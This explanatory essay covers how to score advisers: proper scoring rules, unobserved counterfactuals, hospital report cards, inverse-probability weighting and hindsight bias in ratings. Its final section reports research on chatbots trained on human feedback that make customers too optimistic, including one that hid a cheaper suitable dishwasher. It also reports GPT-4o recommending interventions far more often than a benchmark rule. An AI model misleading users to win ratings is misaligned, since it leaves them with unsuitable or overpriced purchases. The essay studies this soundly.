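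The same problem arises with the treatments, where an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25 for surgery, 0.19 for physiotherapy and 0 for a treatment that never works. An adviser who wants the lowest Brier score will recommend the useless treatment and correctly predict that it will fail.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision maker who maximises expected utility and follows the advice. They prove that if the payment never rewards the adviser for recommending a worse action, it must equal a fixed amount plus a non-negative multiple of the utility obtained (a non-negative affine function of utility). The fixed amount and the multiple can depend on the expected utility that the adviser reports. The payment can strictly reward the adviser for honestly reporting the best action and its expected utility, but nothing else about the action's results.

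Their proof begins with two actions that have the same expected utility. To reward honesty, the payment scheme must give the adviser the same expected payment for recommending either one. If one paid more, slightly improving the other would make it the better action, but the adviser would still expect to earn more by recommending the first. An honest adviser's expected payment can therefore depend only on the expected utility of the recommended action.

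Suppose the adviser believes that an action's outcomes follow a distribution P but considers reporting R, which has the same expected utility and gives positive probability to every outcome that P does. R is then a mixture of P and another distribution Q with the same expected utility. The expected payment for reporting R when R is true is therefore a weighted average of the expected payments for that report when P is true and when Q is true. The honest payment is the same for P, Q and R, so this average equals it. Neither of the two payments can exceed the honest payment, so both must equal it, and the adviser loses nothing by reporting R instead of P.

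The payment therefore has to be a straight-line function of utility. A certain utility of 50 has the same expected utility as an even chance of 0 or 100, so the payment for 50 must be halfway between the payments for 0 and 100. The line can't slope downwards, or the adviser would gain by recommending a worse action.

### A small bonus for accuracy

The theorem rules out payments that work perfectly in every case. Suppose one project has a 0.51 chance of making 100 and otherwise makes nothing, while another makes 50 for certain. The scorer pays the adviser the project's profit plus an accuracy bonus, based on the version of the Brier score that gives 1 for a perfect forecast. If the bonus is 10 times the score, the adviser expects 56 from the risky project and 60 from the safe one, and so wrongly recommends the safe one. If the bonus equals the score, the adviser expects 51.5 from the risky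 project and 51 from the safe one, and so correctly recommends the risky one.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a small enough bonus of this kind keeps both the recommendation and the forecast honest if the scorer knows a minimum gap between the best action and the others. Without a known gap, the scorer can still limit the regret. The accuracy score varies by less than 1 between honest forecasts, so if the scorer multiplies it by w, the adviser never gains by recommending an action whose regret is w or more. A decision maker who can tolerate a small regret can therefore get an honest forecast of every outcome, although a small bonus gives the adviser little reason to work hard on the forecast.

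Chen and colleagues have a result that seems to conflict with Oesterheld and Conitzer's. They prove that if a strictly convex function ranks lotteries as the decision maker does, a payment can strictly reward honest probabilities for all the outcomes of the best action. But when there are three or more outcomes, no strictly convex function ranks lotteries as someone who maximises expected utility does. That person is indifferent between two different lotteries with the same expected utility and any mixture of them, so the function would have to give all of them the same value. A strictly convex function that gives two lotteries the same value gives any mixture of them a lower one.

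A planner who values predictability for its own sake can have such preferences. This planner would accept a slightly lower average profit in return for knowing what to expect, and judges each project by its expected profit plus w times its expected accuracy score. The payment with the accuracy bonus matches this planner's preferences exactly. If a decision maker cares only about expected profit, the same payment sometimes rewards bad advice.

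With only two outcomes, the two results agree. Treatments with the same expected utility must have the same chance of recovery, so an adviser who reveals the expected utility also reveals the probability.

### Scoring an action and its chance of success together

For two outcomes, a simple formula rewards both the right recommendation and an honest probability. The adviser names a treatment and states its chance of success, q. If y is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, the scorer pays

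2qy − q²

If the adviser believes the named treatment works with probability p, the expected payment is

2qp − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected payment is highest when q equals p. An honest report earns p² on average, which is 0.25 for surgery and 0.0625 for physiotherapy, so the adviser does best by recommending surgery and reporting a 0.5 chance. Exaggerating lowers the expected payment, to 0.21 for claiming a 0.7 chance for surgery and to zero for claiming a 0.5 chance for physiotherapy.

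The payment is the same as a bonus of 1 for recovery minus the Brier score.

| Expected payment for an honest report | Surgery (0.50) | Physiotherapy (0.25) | Useless treatment (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 for recovery | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score, as a deduction | −0.25 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The bonus has to outweigh the advantage of recommending a treatment that will predictably fail. If it were only 0.5, surgery and the useless treatment would both earn an average of zero, and physiotherapy would earn less.

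Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret payments like this one as a sale of shares in the decision maker's project. Each share pays 1 if the patient recovers. An adviser who states q buys 2q shares for a total of q². The price per share starts at zero and rises as the adviser buys, reaching q for the last fraction of a share. An adviser who believes the chance of recovery is 0.5 keeps buying until the price per share reaches 0.5, and so buys one share for 0.25. That share is worth 0.5 on average, so the expected profit is 0.25. With physiotherapy, the adviser would buy half a share for 0.0625 and expect a profit of only 0.0625. Owning shares gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best treatment, and the decision maker can infer from the number bought how likely the adviser thinks it is to work.

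In all of Othman and Sandholm's smooth rules for two outcomes, the scorer sells f(q) shares for a total price g(q), where g′(q) = q f′(q), so the last fraction of a share costs q per share. A lump sum is the case in which the number of shares is fixed. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the number of shares must not fall as q rises, a condition Othman and Sandholm seem to have missed. Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that a decision maker who consults several experts generally can't let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

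The formula 2qy − q² has two practical drawbacks. An adviser who said 0.5 owes 0.25 if surgery fails, although adding a flat fee of 1 to every payment would prevent this. The formula also gives the adviser little incentive to recommend the better treatment when success is rare. If one treatment works 10 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, a plain bonus of 1 for recovery pays the adviser 0.05 more on average for recommending the better one, while this formula pays only 0.0075 more.

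Like the clinic's bonus, these payments don't measure how much the advice helped. For a patient with a minor injury who has a 0.9 chance of recovering under either treatment, the adviser earns an average of 0.81 for advice that makes no difference. For the patient choosing between surgery and physiotherapy, good advice doubles the chance of recovery but earns an average of only 0.25. An adviser who recommends surgery and gives a 0.5 chance of recovery receives the same payments whether physiotherapy works for a quarter of such patients or for nearly half.

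## What is lost when only the chosen action's outcome is seen?

A bonus for each recovery can motivate good advice, but the clinic can't calculate the regret because it never sees how its patients would have done with the other treatment. The worse adviser can even look better in the clinic's records.

Suppose the clinic has two advisers, and both recommend surgery to everyone. One sees patients with severe injuries, whose chances of recovery are the ones used so far. The other sees patients with mild injuries, which physiotherapy treats better than surgery does.

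| | Severe injuries | Mild injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with surgery (recommended) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chance of recovery with physiotherapy (never seen) | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Recovery rate in the clinic's records | 50% | 80% |
| Regret per patient | 0 | 0.10 |

The adviser who sees mild injuries has the better record, even though one more patient in ten would recover with physiotherapy than with the surgery this adviser recommends. The other adviser's recommendations could not be better. A longer record wouldn't reveal this, because it would only make the clinic more certain of the two recovery rates, 50 and 80 per cent. If physiotherapy worked for 70 per cent of mild injuries instead of 90, recommending surgery would be right, but the clinic's records would look the same.

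### Declining hard cases

Ranking advisers by recovery rate also gives them a reason to avoid severe injuries. Suppose an adviser sees 100 severe and 100 mild cases and recommends the better treatment for each. On average, 50 of the severe cases and 90 of the mild ones recover, so the recovery rate is 70 per cent. The adviser can raise this rate to 90 per cent by declining every severe case. If the patients turned away have physiotherapy elsewhere, only 25 recover, and total recoveries fall from 140 to 115.

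Something similar seems to have happened in American heart surgery. New York began publishing report cards on hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared these states with the rest of the country, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending and days in hospital over the previous year. By these measures, the report cards lowered the average illness of patients who had bypass surgery by 4 to 5 per cent, relative to the trend elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can hardly turn away, became no healthier.

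Sicker heart attack patients did worse after the report cards. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4 per cent. Their death rate rose significantly under only one of the two start dates the researchers tried for New York's policy. These estimates assume that no other change in the two states affected heart patients at the same time. Dranove and colleagues studied everyone who had a heart attack because deaths can fall among surgical patients while rising among all the people who might have had surgery.

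The published death rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were. But surgeons know things about their patients that no database records, so they can turn away people who are sicker than the data suggest. Less skilled surgeons also have a reason to prefer healthy patients, because their results with those patients are nearly as good as anyone's. Even if the adjustment is right on average, a surgeon may fear the publicity from a few unlucky deaths more than they value the credit for a few lucky survivals.

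Report cards had benefits too. Dranove and colleagues found signs that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, cite a study in which New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent between 1989 and 1992, though some of that fall could be because patients were healthier in ways the adjustment missed. They describe avoiding high-risk patients as the most consistently documented side effect of public reporting. In one survey they cite, 66 per cent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient who needed surgery for a torn aorta, for which the state didn't publish results.

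### Grading advisers against their own predictions

The clinic might try to adjust for how difficult each case is by asking advisers to predict each patient's chance of recovery and crediting them when patients do better than predicted. If an adviser states a probability q, the score is y − q, where y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. An adviser who believes the chance is p expects a score of p − q, which is highest when q is zero.

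An adviser who honestly predicts 0.5 for severe injuries scores zero on average, but by predicting 0.2 can make patients appear to do 30 points better than expected. An adviser who wrongly recommends surgery for mild injuries can get the same result by predicting 0.5. Della Penna proposes a principle for paid advice that advisers should not write the answer key for their own evaluation. This score lets them do so because it judges the outcome against the adviser's own prediction, whereas the Brier score judges the prediction against the outcome.

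If the clinic takes its predictions from other clinics' records instead, advisers can't gain by understating. But the prediction then reflects the treatment those clinics usually give. If those clinics all operate on mild injuries, the predicted recovery rate is 80 per cent, and the adviser with a regret of 0.10 per patient looks average.

### Patients who ignore the advice

Some patients decline the treatment that the adviser recommends, but their results may not show how the other patients would have done without it, because people who follow advice often differ from people who don't.

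Suppose half of the patients with severe injuries are fit and half are frail. Surgery works for 70 per cent of the fit and 30 per cent of the frail, while physiotherapy works for 45 and 5 per cent, so the overall rates are still 50 and 25 per cent. If 80 per cent of the fit patients agree to surgery but only 20 per cent of the frail ones do, 62 per cent of those who follow the advice recover, compared with 13 per cent of those who don't. This 49-point gap is nearly twice the real benefit of surgery. Even if physiotherapy worked as well as surgery for both groups, the recovery rate would be 24 points higher among patients who followed the advice.

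In the Coronary Drug Project, a large trial of drugs for heart disease, patients who took their placebo as instructed had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those who didn't, according to *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. The pills presumably did nothing. The difference between the drug clofibrate and the placebo was far smaller. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* gives five-year death rates of 20.0 per cent for patients assigned to clofibrate and 20.9 per cent for those assigned to the placebo.

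### A programme that seemed to work

In Camden, New Jersey, a team of nurses, social workers and health workers visits frequently hospitalised patients to coordinate their care after they go home. The programme drew national attention, and federal money helped expand versions of it to other cities. The evidence at that point included a comparison of 36 patients' health spending before and after they took part.

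*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. All had been in hospital at least once in the previous six months. Within 180 days of going home, 62.3 per cent of the programme's patients were back in hospital, compared with 61.7 per cent of the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from about 6 percentage points in the programme's favour to 8 against it, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit.

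Without the control group, the programme would have appeared to cut its patients' chance of a hospital admission by 38 percentage points, the difference between the six months before they joined and the six months after. Admissions fell by a similar amount in the control group. Patients had entered the trial when they were unusually ill, and unusually ill people tend to improve with or without treatment, which statisticians call regression to the mean. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead used the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, the chance of an admission appeared to rise by 29 points. *Digital health tools and point solutions* warns that companies selling digital health programmes sometimes still calculate savings by comparing patients' costs with those of the year before.

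In a later analysis of the trial, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023), Yang, Wiest and colleagues found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more. They suggest that comparing everyone assigned to each group missed a real effect. That is possible, but the programme struggled to reach patients without stable housing or a telephone, who may have been more likely to return to hospital anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to identify which people in the control group would have participated.

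### Choosing at random

A clinic can find out how the other treatment works and still follow the advice most of the time. It gives each patient the recommended treatment with probability 0.9 and the other treatment with probability 0.1. It then divides each result by the probability of the treatment the patient received. If surgery was recommended, a recovery after surgery counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and a recovery after physiotherapy counts as 10. To estimate a treatment's recovery rate, the clinic adds up the weighted recoveries for that treatment and divides by the total number of patients, including those who had the other treatment.

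This method, called inverse-probability weighting, is unbiased. If the clinic gives a treatment with probability π, and the patient would recover under it with probability r, the patient's expected contribution to the total is

π × (r/π) + (1 − π) × 0 = r

The proof requires π to be above zero, and the draw must not depend on the patient's prospects.

Among 1,000 patients with severe injuries, about 900 have surgery, of whom 450 recover, and about 100 have physiotherapy, of whom 25 recover. After weighting, these recoveries count as 500 for surgery and 250 for physiotherapy. The estimated recovery rates are 50 and 25 per cent, so the clinic can see that the advice was right. Among 1,000 patients with mild injuries, the weighted totals are 800 for surgery and 900 for physiotherapy, so the clinic can also see the regret of 0.10.

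Chen and colleagues use the same division to score forecasts for actions that the decision maker may not take. They compare this to marking exams when a teaching assistant has time to mark only one question on each. If every question has some chance of being picked, and the assistant divides the mark for the picked question by that chance, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

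The weights make the estimates noisy. Each patient with a severe injury has a 0.025 chance of adding 10 to the physiotherapy total and otherwise adds nothing, so the variance per patient is 2.44. If the clinic could observe the outcome of physiotherapy in every patient, the variance would be 0.19. The clinic therefore needs about 975 patients instead of 75 to estimate physiotherapy's recovery rate with a standard error of 0.05. Some of this noise comes from chance variation in how many patients get physiotherapy. When everyone has the same 0.1 chance of getting it, the clinic can average the results of those who did, and about 750 patients are enough. Weighting is more useful when the probabilities differ from patient to patient.

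Exploring also means that fewer patients recover. Giving one patient in ten a treatment whose chance of working is 0.25 lower reduces the average chance of recovery by 0.025, so the clinic would expect to lose about 24 recoveries among 975 patients. Exploring more often gives an answer sooner but loses more recoveries along the way. The next table shows what the clinic needs to estimate the difference between the two treatments, again by weighting and with a standard error of 0.05.

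| Chance of getting the treatment not recommended | Patients needed | Recoveries lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,200 | 25 |
| 10% | about 1,200 | 30 |
| 50% | 575 | 72 |

If the advice is wrong, exploring helps patients. Giving physiotherapy to one in ten patients with mild injuries, even though the adviser didn't recommend it, adds about one recovery per hundred of these patients.

### When random choice is unacceptable

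A clinic that already knew surgery doubled the chance of recovery could hardly justify randomly denying it to one patient in ten. Random choice is easier to defend when experts disagree about which option is better, a bad result is not catastrophic, and the people affected consent. Ethics boards at four institutions approved the Camden trial, and 809 of the 1,442 eligible patients agreed in writing to take part.

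When a judge has to make the decision, researchers can't assign it at random, but they can randomise whether the judge sees a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to require cash bail from people who have been arrested. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers counted a decision as an error if the judge required bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or released someone without bail who then got into trouble.

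When the judge requires bail, nobody sees what the person would have done without it. But the error rates with and without the recommendation can still be compared. Let b be the unknown share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. The share of cases in which the judge requires bail unnecessarily is b minus the share released who stay out of trouble. The total error rate is therefore

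b − (share released who stay out of trouble) + (share released who do not)

Random assignment makes b the same on average in both halves of the experiment, so it cancels when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other. That leaves only the people released without bail, whose behaviour is on record. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions.

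Comparing the judge with the algorithm acting alone is harder. In 89 of the 943 cases that the judge decided without seeing the recommendation, the judge required bail and the algorithm would not have. Either the judge or the algorithm was wrong in each of these cases, but nobody knows which. They make up 9.4 per cent of the total, so the difference between the two error rates is uncertain by up to 19 percentage points. The other half of the experiment narrows this range, and the researchers could still conclude that the algorithm alone would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did.

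If treatment wasn't randomised, analysts can estimate each patient's probability of receiving each treatment from past records and use those estimates in the weights. In the example of fit and frail patients, a clinic that recorded fitness would divide the surgery results of fit patients by 0.8 and those of frail patients by 0.2. It would do the same for physiotherapy with the probabilities reversed, and get the correct rates of 50 and 25 per cent. A clinic that hadn't recorded fitness would divide everything by 0.5 and get the misleading gap of 49 points.

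This approach assumes that, among patients who look alike in the records, the choice of treatment was unrelated to their prospects (unconfoundedness), and that every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment (overlap). If no frail patient had surgery, for instance, analysts can't use weighting to estimate how surgery would have worked for frail patients. Analysts can check overlap in the data, but they generally can't check unconfoundedness because it depends on factors the records leave out.

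The placebo patients in the Coronary Drug Project offer a rare test of statistical adjustment, because taking a placebo should have almost no effect on survival. A 1980 analysis adjusted for many differences between patients who took their pills and those who didn't, but a gap in survival remained. A 2016 reanalysis used inverse-probability weights and information collected during the trial, among other changes, and reduced the gap from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5, with a confidence interval that included zero. With a real drug, analysts wouldn't have known the true effect, and the 1980 methods could have led them to conclude that the pills saved lives.

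## What happens when the scorer does not know what the user values?

A clinic that had randomly assigned thousands of patients to treatments would know how often each one works, but to say which was right for a patient who dreads surgery, it would also need to know that patient's utilities. The frost example isolates this problem because the scorer lacks only the grower's costs.

### The action threshold

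The C/L rule for frost protection comes from comparing two expected costs. Protecting the crop costs C whatever the weather, while leaving it unprotected has an expected cost of pL, where p is the probability of frost and L is the loss if frost occurs. Protecting is cheaper when p is above C/L, so C/L is the grower's action threshold. If protection prevents only a fraction s of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(sL). A grower who pays 20 to prevent four-fifths of a loss of 100 should protect when the probability of frost is above 0.25, rather than 0.2.

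Suppose two growers each have 100 to lose and protection works perfectly. One can protect the crop with sprinklers for 20, while the other has to burn fuel in heaters for 50. The scorer doesn't know who has which equipment and assumes a cost of 35 for both.

| Frost probability 0.3 | Sprinkler grower | Heater grower | Scorer's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of protecting | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Expected cost of leaving the crop | 30 | 30 | 30 |
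| Action threshold | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Better action | Protect | Leave it | Leave it |

If the scorer charges the adviser what it estimates each grower pays, the adviser expects a charge of 35 for "protect" and 30 for "leave it", and so tells both growers to leave their crops unprotected. This is right for the heater grower but costs the sprinkler grower 10 on average. The scorer still calculates a regret of zero for this advice, and would calculate a regret of 5 for an adviser who correctly told the sprinkler grower to protect.

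The scorer can't learn what protection costs the user from better weather records. After a thousand such nights, it can confirm that frost comes 30 per cent of the time and that an unprotected crop loses 30 a night on average. But the records would be the same if protection cost 20, 35 or 50, so the scorer only becomes more confident that "leave it" is better than protecting the crop at a cost it made up.

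At a frost probability of 0.3, no single recommendation suits both growers. Telling them both to protect would save the sprinkler grower 10 and cost the heater grower 20, so "leave it" is the better blanket recommendation. The adviser could avoid the problem by telling both growers that the chance is 0.3 and letting each apply their own threshold.

A wrong assumption does harm only when the probability of frost falls between the assumed threshold and the true one. For the sprinkler grower that range runs from 0.2 to 0.35, and the regret grows from zero at the bottom to 15 at the top. If every frost probability from 0 to 1 were equally common, the average regret per night would be

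L(t − t′)²/2

where t is the true threshold and t′ the assumed one. Here that comes to about 1.1. Halving the error in the threshold would cut it to a quarter, so a scorer with a rough idea of a user's costs can do quite well over a wide mix of nights. It does much worse if most nights have a frost probability near 0.3.

### Inferring the threshold

The scorer might try to infer the growers' costs from what they do. A grower who protects when the published forecast is 0.3, but not when it is 0.15, seems to have a threshold between the two. This assumes the grower believes the forecast. A heater grower whose orchard lies in a frost hollow might protect on the same nights, because a forecast of 0.3 for the district means a 0.6 chance of frost in the hollow.

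Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested how well a statistical model could separate beliefs from utilities in simulated choices. The model accurately estimated how reliably a chooser picked the option with the higher expected utility. But the choices provided little information about the beliefs and utilities themselves, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Including choices with known probabilities should, in principle, identify the utilities, but in the simulations it narrowed the estimates by less than 1 per cent when the total number of choices stayed the same.

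Asking the user is simpler. If a grower can say at what chance of frost they would start protecting their crop, that chance is the threshold. Baron and Hershey asked a similar question about a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. They asked how much ten more years with chest pain and no operation would be worth on a scale where death from surgery is 0 and a successful operation is 100. The operation has an expected value of 92, so it is right for a patient who answers 85 and wrong for one who answers 95, but a surgeon's record of successes and deaths does not distinguish between these patients.

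Researchers who evaluate AI advice often have to assume a threshold. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) had GPT-4o, by then an old model, advise on which of 800 Open University students needed help. Eight weeks into their courses, it recommended some action for 73 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent for a benchmark rule. Atkinson calls this intervention bias, but also wrote the benchmark rule, which uses the students' final results. Those results aren't enough to show whether the model recommended too much help, because that depends on how bad an unnecessary phone call is compared with a failure that a call might have prevented.

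Atkinson, whose company develops an alternative to such chatbots, found that smaller models trained on the rule's decisions reproduced them closely. They would presumably have learned a stricter or looser rule just as easily. When Atkinson prompted GPT-4o not to over-intervene, it intervened too little by the same benchmark.

### Ratings as a substitute for utility

A scorer who doesn't know the user's utilities can ask the user to grade the advice after seeing the outcome. This hindsight rating can easily be wrong about a single decision.

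A rating used as a reward, though, only has to be right on average. Suppose the user's rating is a + bU, where U is the utility of what happened and b is positive. The expected rating is then a + bE[U], so the advice with the highest expected utility earns the highest expected rating. If the sprinkler grower rates each night by its cost, the right advice, "protect", averages −20, and "leave it" averages −30. The scorer doesn't need to know what the sprinklers cost, because the grower's ratings already reflect it.

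The ratings can be too generous or too harsh. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) note in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* that managers' ratings of employees tend to be lenient and to cluster near the middle of the scale. These biases wouldn't distort a reward if they only added the same amount to every rating or shrank all the gaps between ratings in the same proportion. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem implies that ratings that aren't a linear function of utility can reward bad advice.

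A user might have two options. Option X has a 90 per cent chance of a utility of +1 and a 10 per cent chance of −100. Option Y has a 60 per cent chance of +2 and a 40 per cent chance of −1.

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | +1 (90%) | +2 (60%) |
| Bad result | −100 (10%) | −1 (40%) |
| Expected utility | −9.1 | 0.8 |
| Thumbs-up rate | 90% | 60% |
| Average on a scale of 0, 20, 80 and 100 | 72 | 68 |

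If users give a thumbs up for any gain and a thumbs down for any loss, an adviser who wants approval will recommend X, at a regret of 9.9 per user. The thumbs-up rate has the same flaw as the lump-sum bonus that favoured the solar project over the more profitable wind project. The thumbs-up rate is safe for the clinic's patients, who care only about recovering. They have just two levels of utility, so any scale that puts recovery above non-recovery is linear in utility.

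A finer scale may not be enough. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users, converts their reactions into scores of 100 for "exactly right", 80 for "acceptable", 20 for "needs adjusting" and 0 for "wrong". If users of X and Y gave these scores to utilities of +2, +1, −1 and −100, X would average 72 and Y 68. X's lead is much smaller than with thumbs, but X still scores higher because the scale puts only 20 points between a minor annoyance and a disaster.

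On a linear scale from 0 for the disaster to 100 for the best result, a loss of 1 would score 97. X would then average 89 and Y 99. Few users would give 97 to advice that left them slightly worse off, especially if they did not know a disaster was possible.

Even with linear ratings, many people may have to try an option before a rare disaster shows up in its average. If ten people try X, there is a 35 per cent chance that nobody has a bad result. The expected gap between the average ratings of X and Y reaches two standard errors only when about 38 people have tried each.

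Capped scales also undervalue rare successes. An option with a 90 per cent chance of losing 1 and a 10 per cent chance of gaining 100 has an expected utility of 9.1 but a thumbs-up rate of 10 per cent.

AI developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer instead of asking for a rating, and this can fail in the same way. If users compare the result of X with the result of doing nothing, which has a utility of zero, 90 per cent will prefer X. If they compare it with the result of Y, 64 per cent will prefer Y. The majority is correct in this second comparison, but only because of the particular numbers in this example.

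Users who don't respond can distort the figures further. The scoring instructions in *Learning through Discernment* treat silence as unclear. If half of the dissatisfied users of X and Y left without responding and the scorer ignored them, the thumbs-up rates would rise to 95 and 75 per cent.

### How people rate decisions in hindsight

People's ratings of a decision depend partly on its outcome. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with the heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points, or 0.90 standard deviations of the difference between paired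 ratings.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should matter when they rated a decision. Seven said they should ignore it, but those seven still rated successful decisions more highly.

In a later experiment, the better outcome followed the worse decision. Another student chose which of two decks to draw a card from, and a red card won $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the make-up of the other. The student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer reds, but not after a red one. So a student who switched after losing the first draw made a better decision than one who switched after winning it. Yet when the student won both draws, 13 of the 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing.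 When the student lost both draws, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey also tested whether the result of the rejected option affected ratings. They asked 40 students to rate, on a scale from −30 to 30, other people's choices between gambles, and told them how the rejected gamble would have turned out. In one case, a man could choose between $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300.

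| The man's choice | Gamble wins | Gamble loses |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Takes the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

If he takes the $200, he has the same amount of money however the gamble would have ended, but the students rated his decision 5.8 points higher if he would have lost. Across all the gambles, the result of the rejected option shifted ratings by 5.03 points and the result of the chosen option by 9.91. Based on the paper's test statistics, these effects are about 0.66 and 0.85 standard deviations.

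If ratings rose in proportion to the difference between the two results, they would still reward good advice, because the option with the higher expected utility would get the higher rating on average. The ratings in this experiment were not proportional to that difference. Weighted by the chances of winning and losing, they average 4.7 for the gamble and 10.5 for the $200. An adviser paid according to these ratings would recommend the $200, although the gamble is worth $240 on average. That advice would suit a cautious user, but not one who wanted to maximise expected winnings.

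In another case the choice was between $100 for certain and an even chance of $200. The students gave an average rating of 3.0 to someone who took the gamble and won, but 12.4 to someone who took the $100 and then learned that the gamble would have won, even though the winner got twice as much money. The students seem to have been judging whether they approved of the risk as well as the outcome, so a scorer who used their ratings to measure utility would partly be measuring the students' attitudes to risk.

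*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated the heart surgery case in 2023 with 692 people recruited online. Each person read about either a success or a failure, so nobody could compare the two. When a physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. These effects are larger than those in the original study, but they are hard to compare because the design changed. The replication also covered only one medical scenario.

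Only 44 participants in the replication shared the decision analysts' view, saying that the outcome definitely or probably shouldn't count. Even they rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher than unsuccessful ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

The physician's rating dropped by 1.36 points after a death, which is too much for judging a single decision, since the risk was 8 per cent either way. But the drop might be much too small if the ratings were used as a reward. If raters didn't know the risk and rated every operation as these participants did, a physician whose choices doubled the death rate to 16 per cent would lose only 0.11 points on average, on a scale with a range of 6.

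### Chatbots trained on ratings before and after the outcome

Many AI developers train chatbots on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually give this feedback straight after a conversation, before they know how the advice worked out, so a chatbot can improve its ratings by making users too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collecting the feedback later helps.

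In Liang and colleagues' main test, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products and needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has the full specifications, but the customer has to ask about them. The researchers trained some chatbots on feedback given once the customer had decided what to buy, and others on feedback given after the customer had learned more about the result of that choice.

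With partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the chosen product, while full hindsight, which Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, gives the customer all the information, including what the other products offered. Partial hindsight is more realistic because people rarely learn much about products they didn't buy.

In training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It predicted what would happen and chose which of two shops had given better service. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small by 2025 standards. As a check, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people per scenario to compare the shops in ten of the scenarios, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten.

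Liang and colleagues argue for simulated hindsight on the grounds that a chatbot can change what customers expect but not the simulated outcomes they see afterwards, so errors in the simulation don't reward the chatbot for misleading them. In one test on Llama-2-7B, immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model, which was less accurate, simulated the outcomes.

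Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with partial hindsight.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

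The two groups were about equally satisfied until they learned whether their purchases met their needs. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product, so it measures regret in the everyday sense. This finding is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters when a chatbot can mislead its users.

A chatbot trained with partial hindsight could still mislead customers in one way, by leaving out a better option. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot presented the $950 model as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The customer would find that the racks adjusted and be satisfied, without ever learning about the cheaper model. With full hindsight, the customer would have known about it and could have rated the chatbot lower.

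*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes treating people's preferences as judgments of how far an answer falls short of the alternatives they imagine. If people do judge advice this way, an adviser can also improve its ratings by making the alternatives look worse, as the dishwasher chatbot did by leaving one out.

### Who defined the utility?

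Liang and colleagues chose the formula for "true utility" in this experiment. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one scores 0.77.

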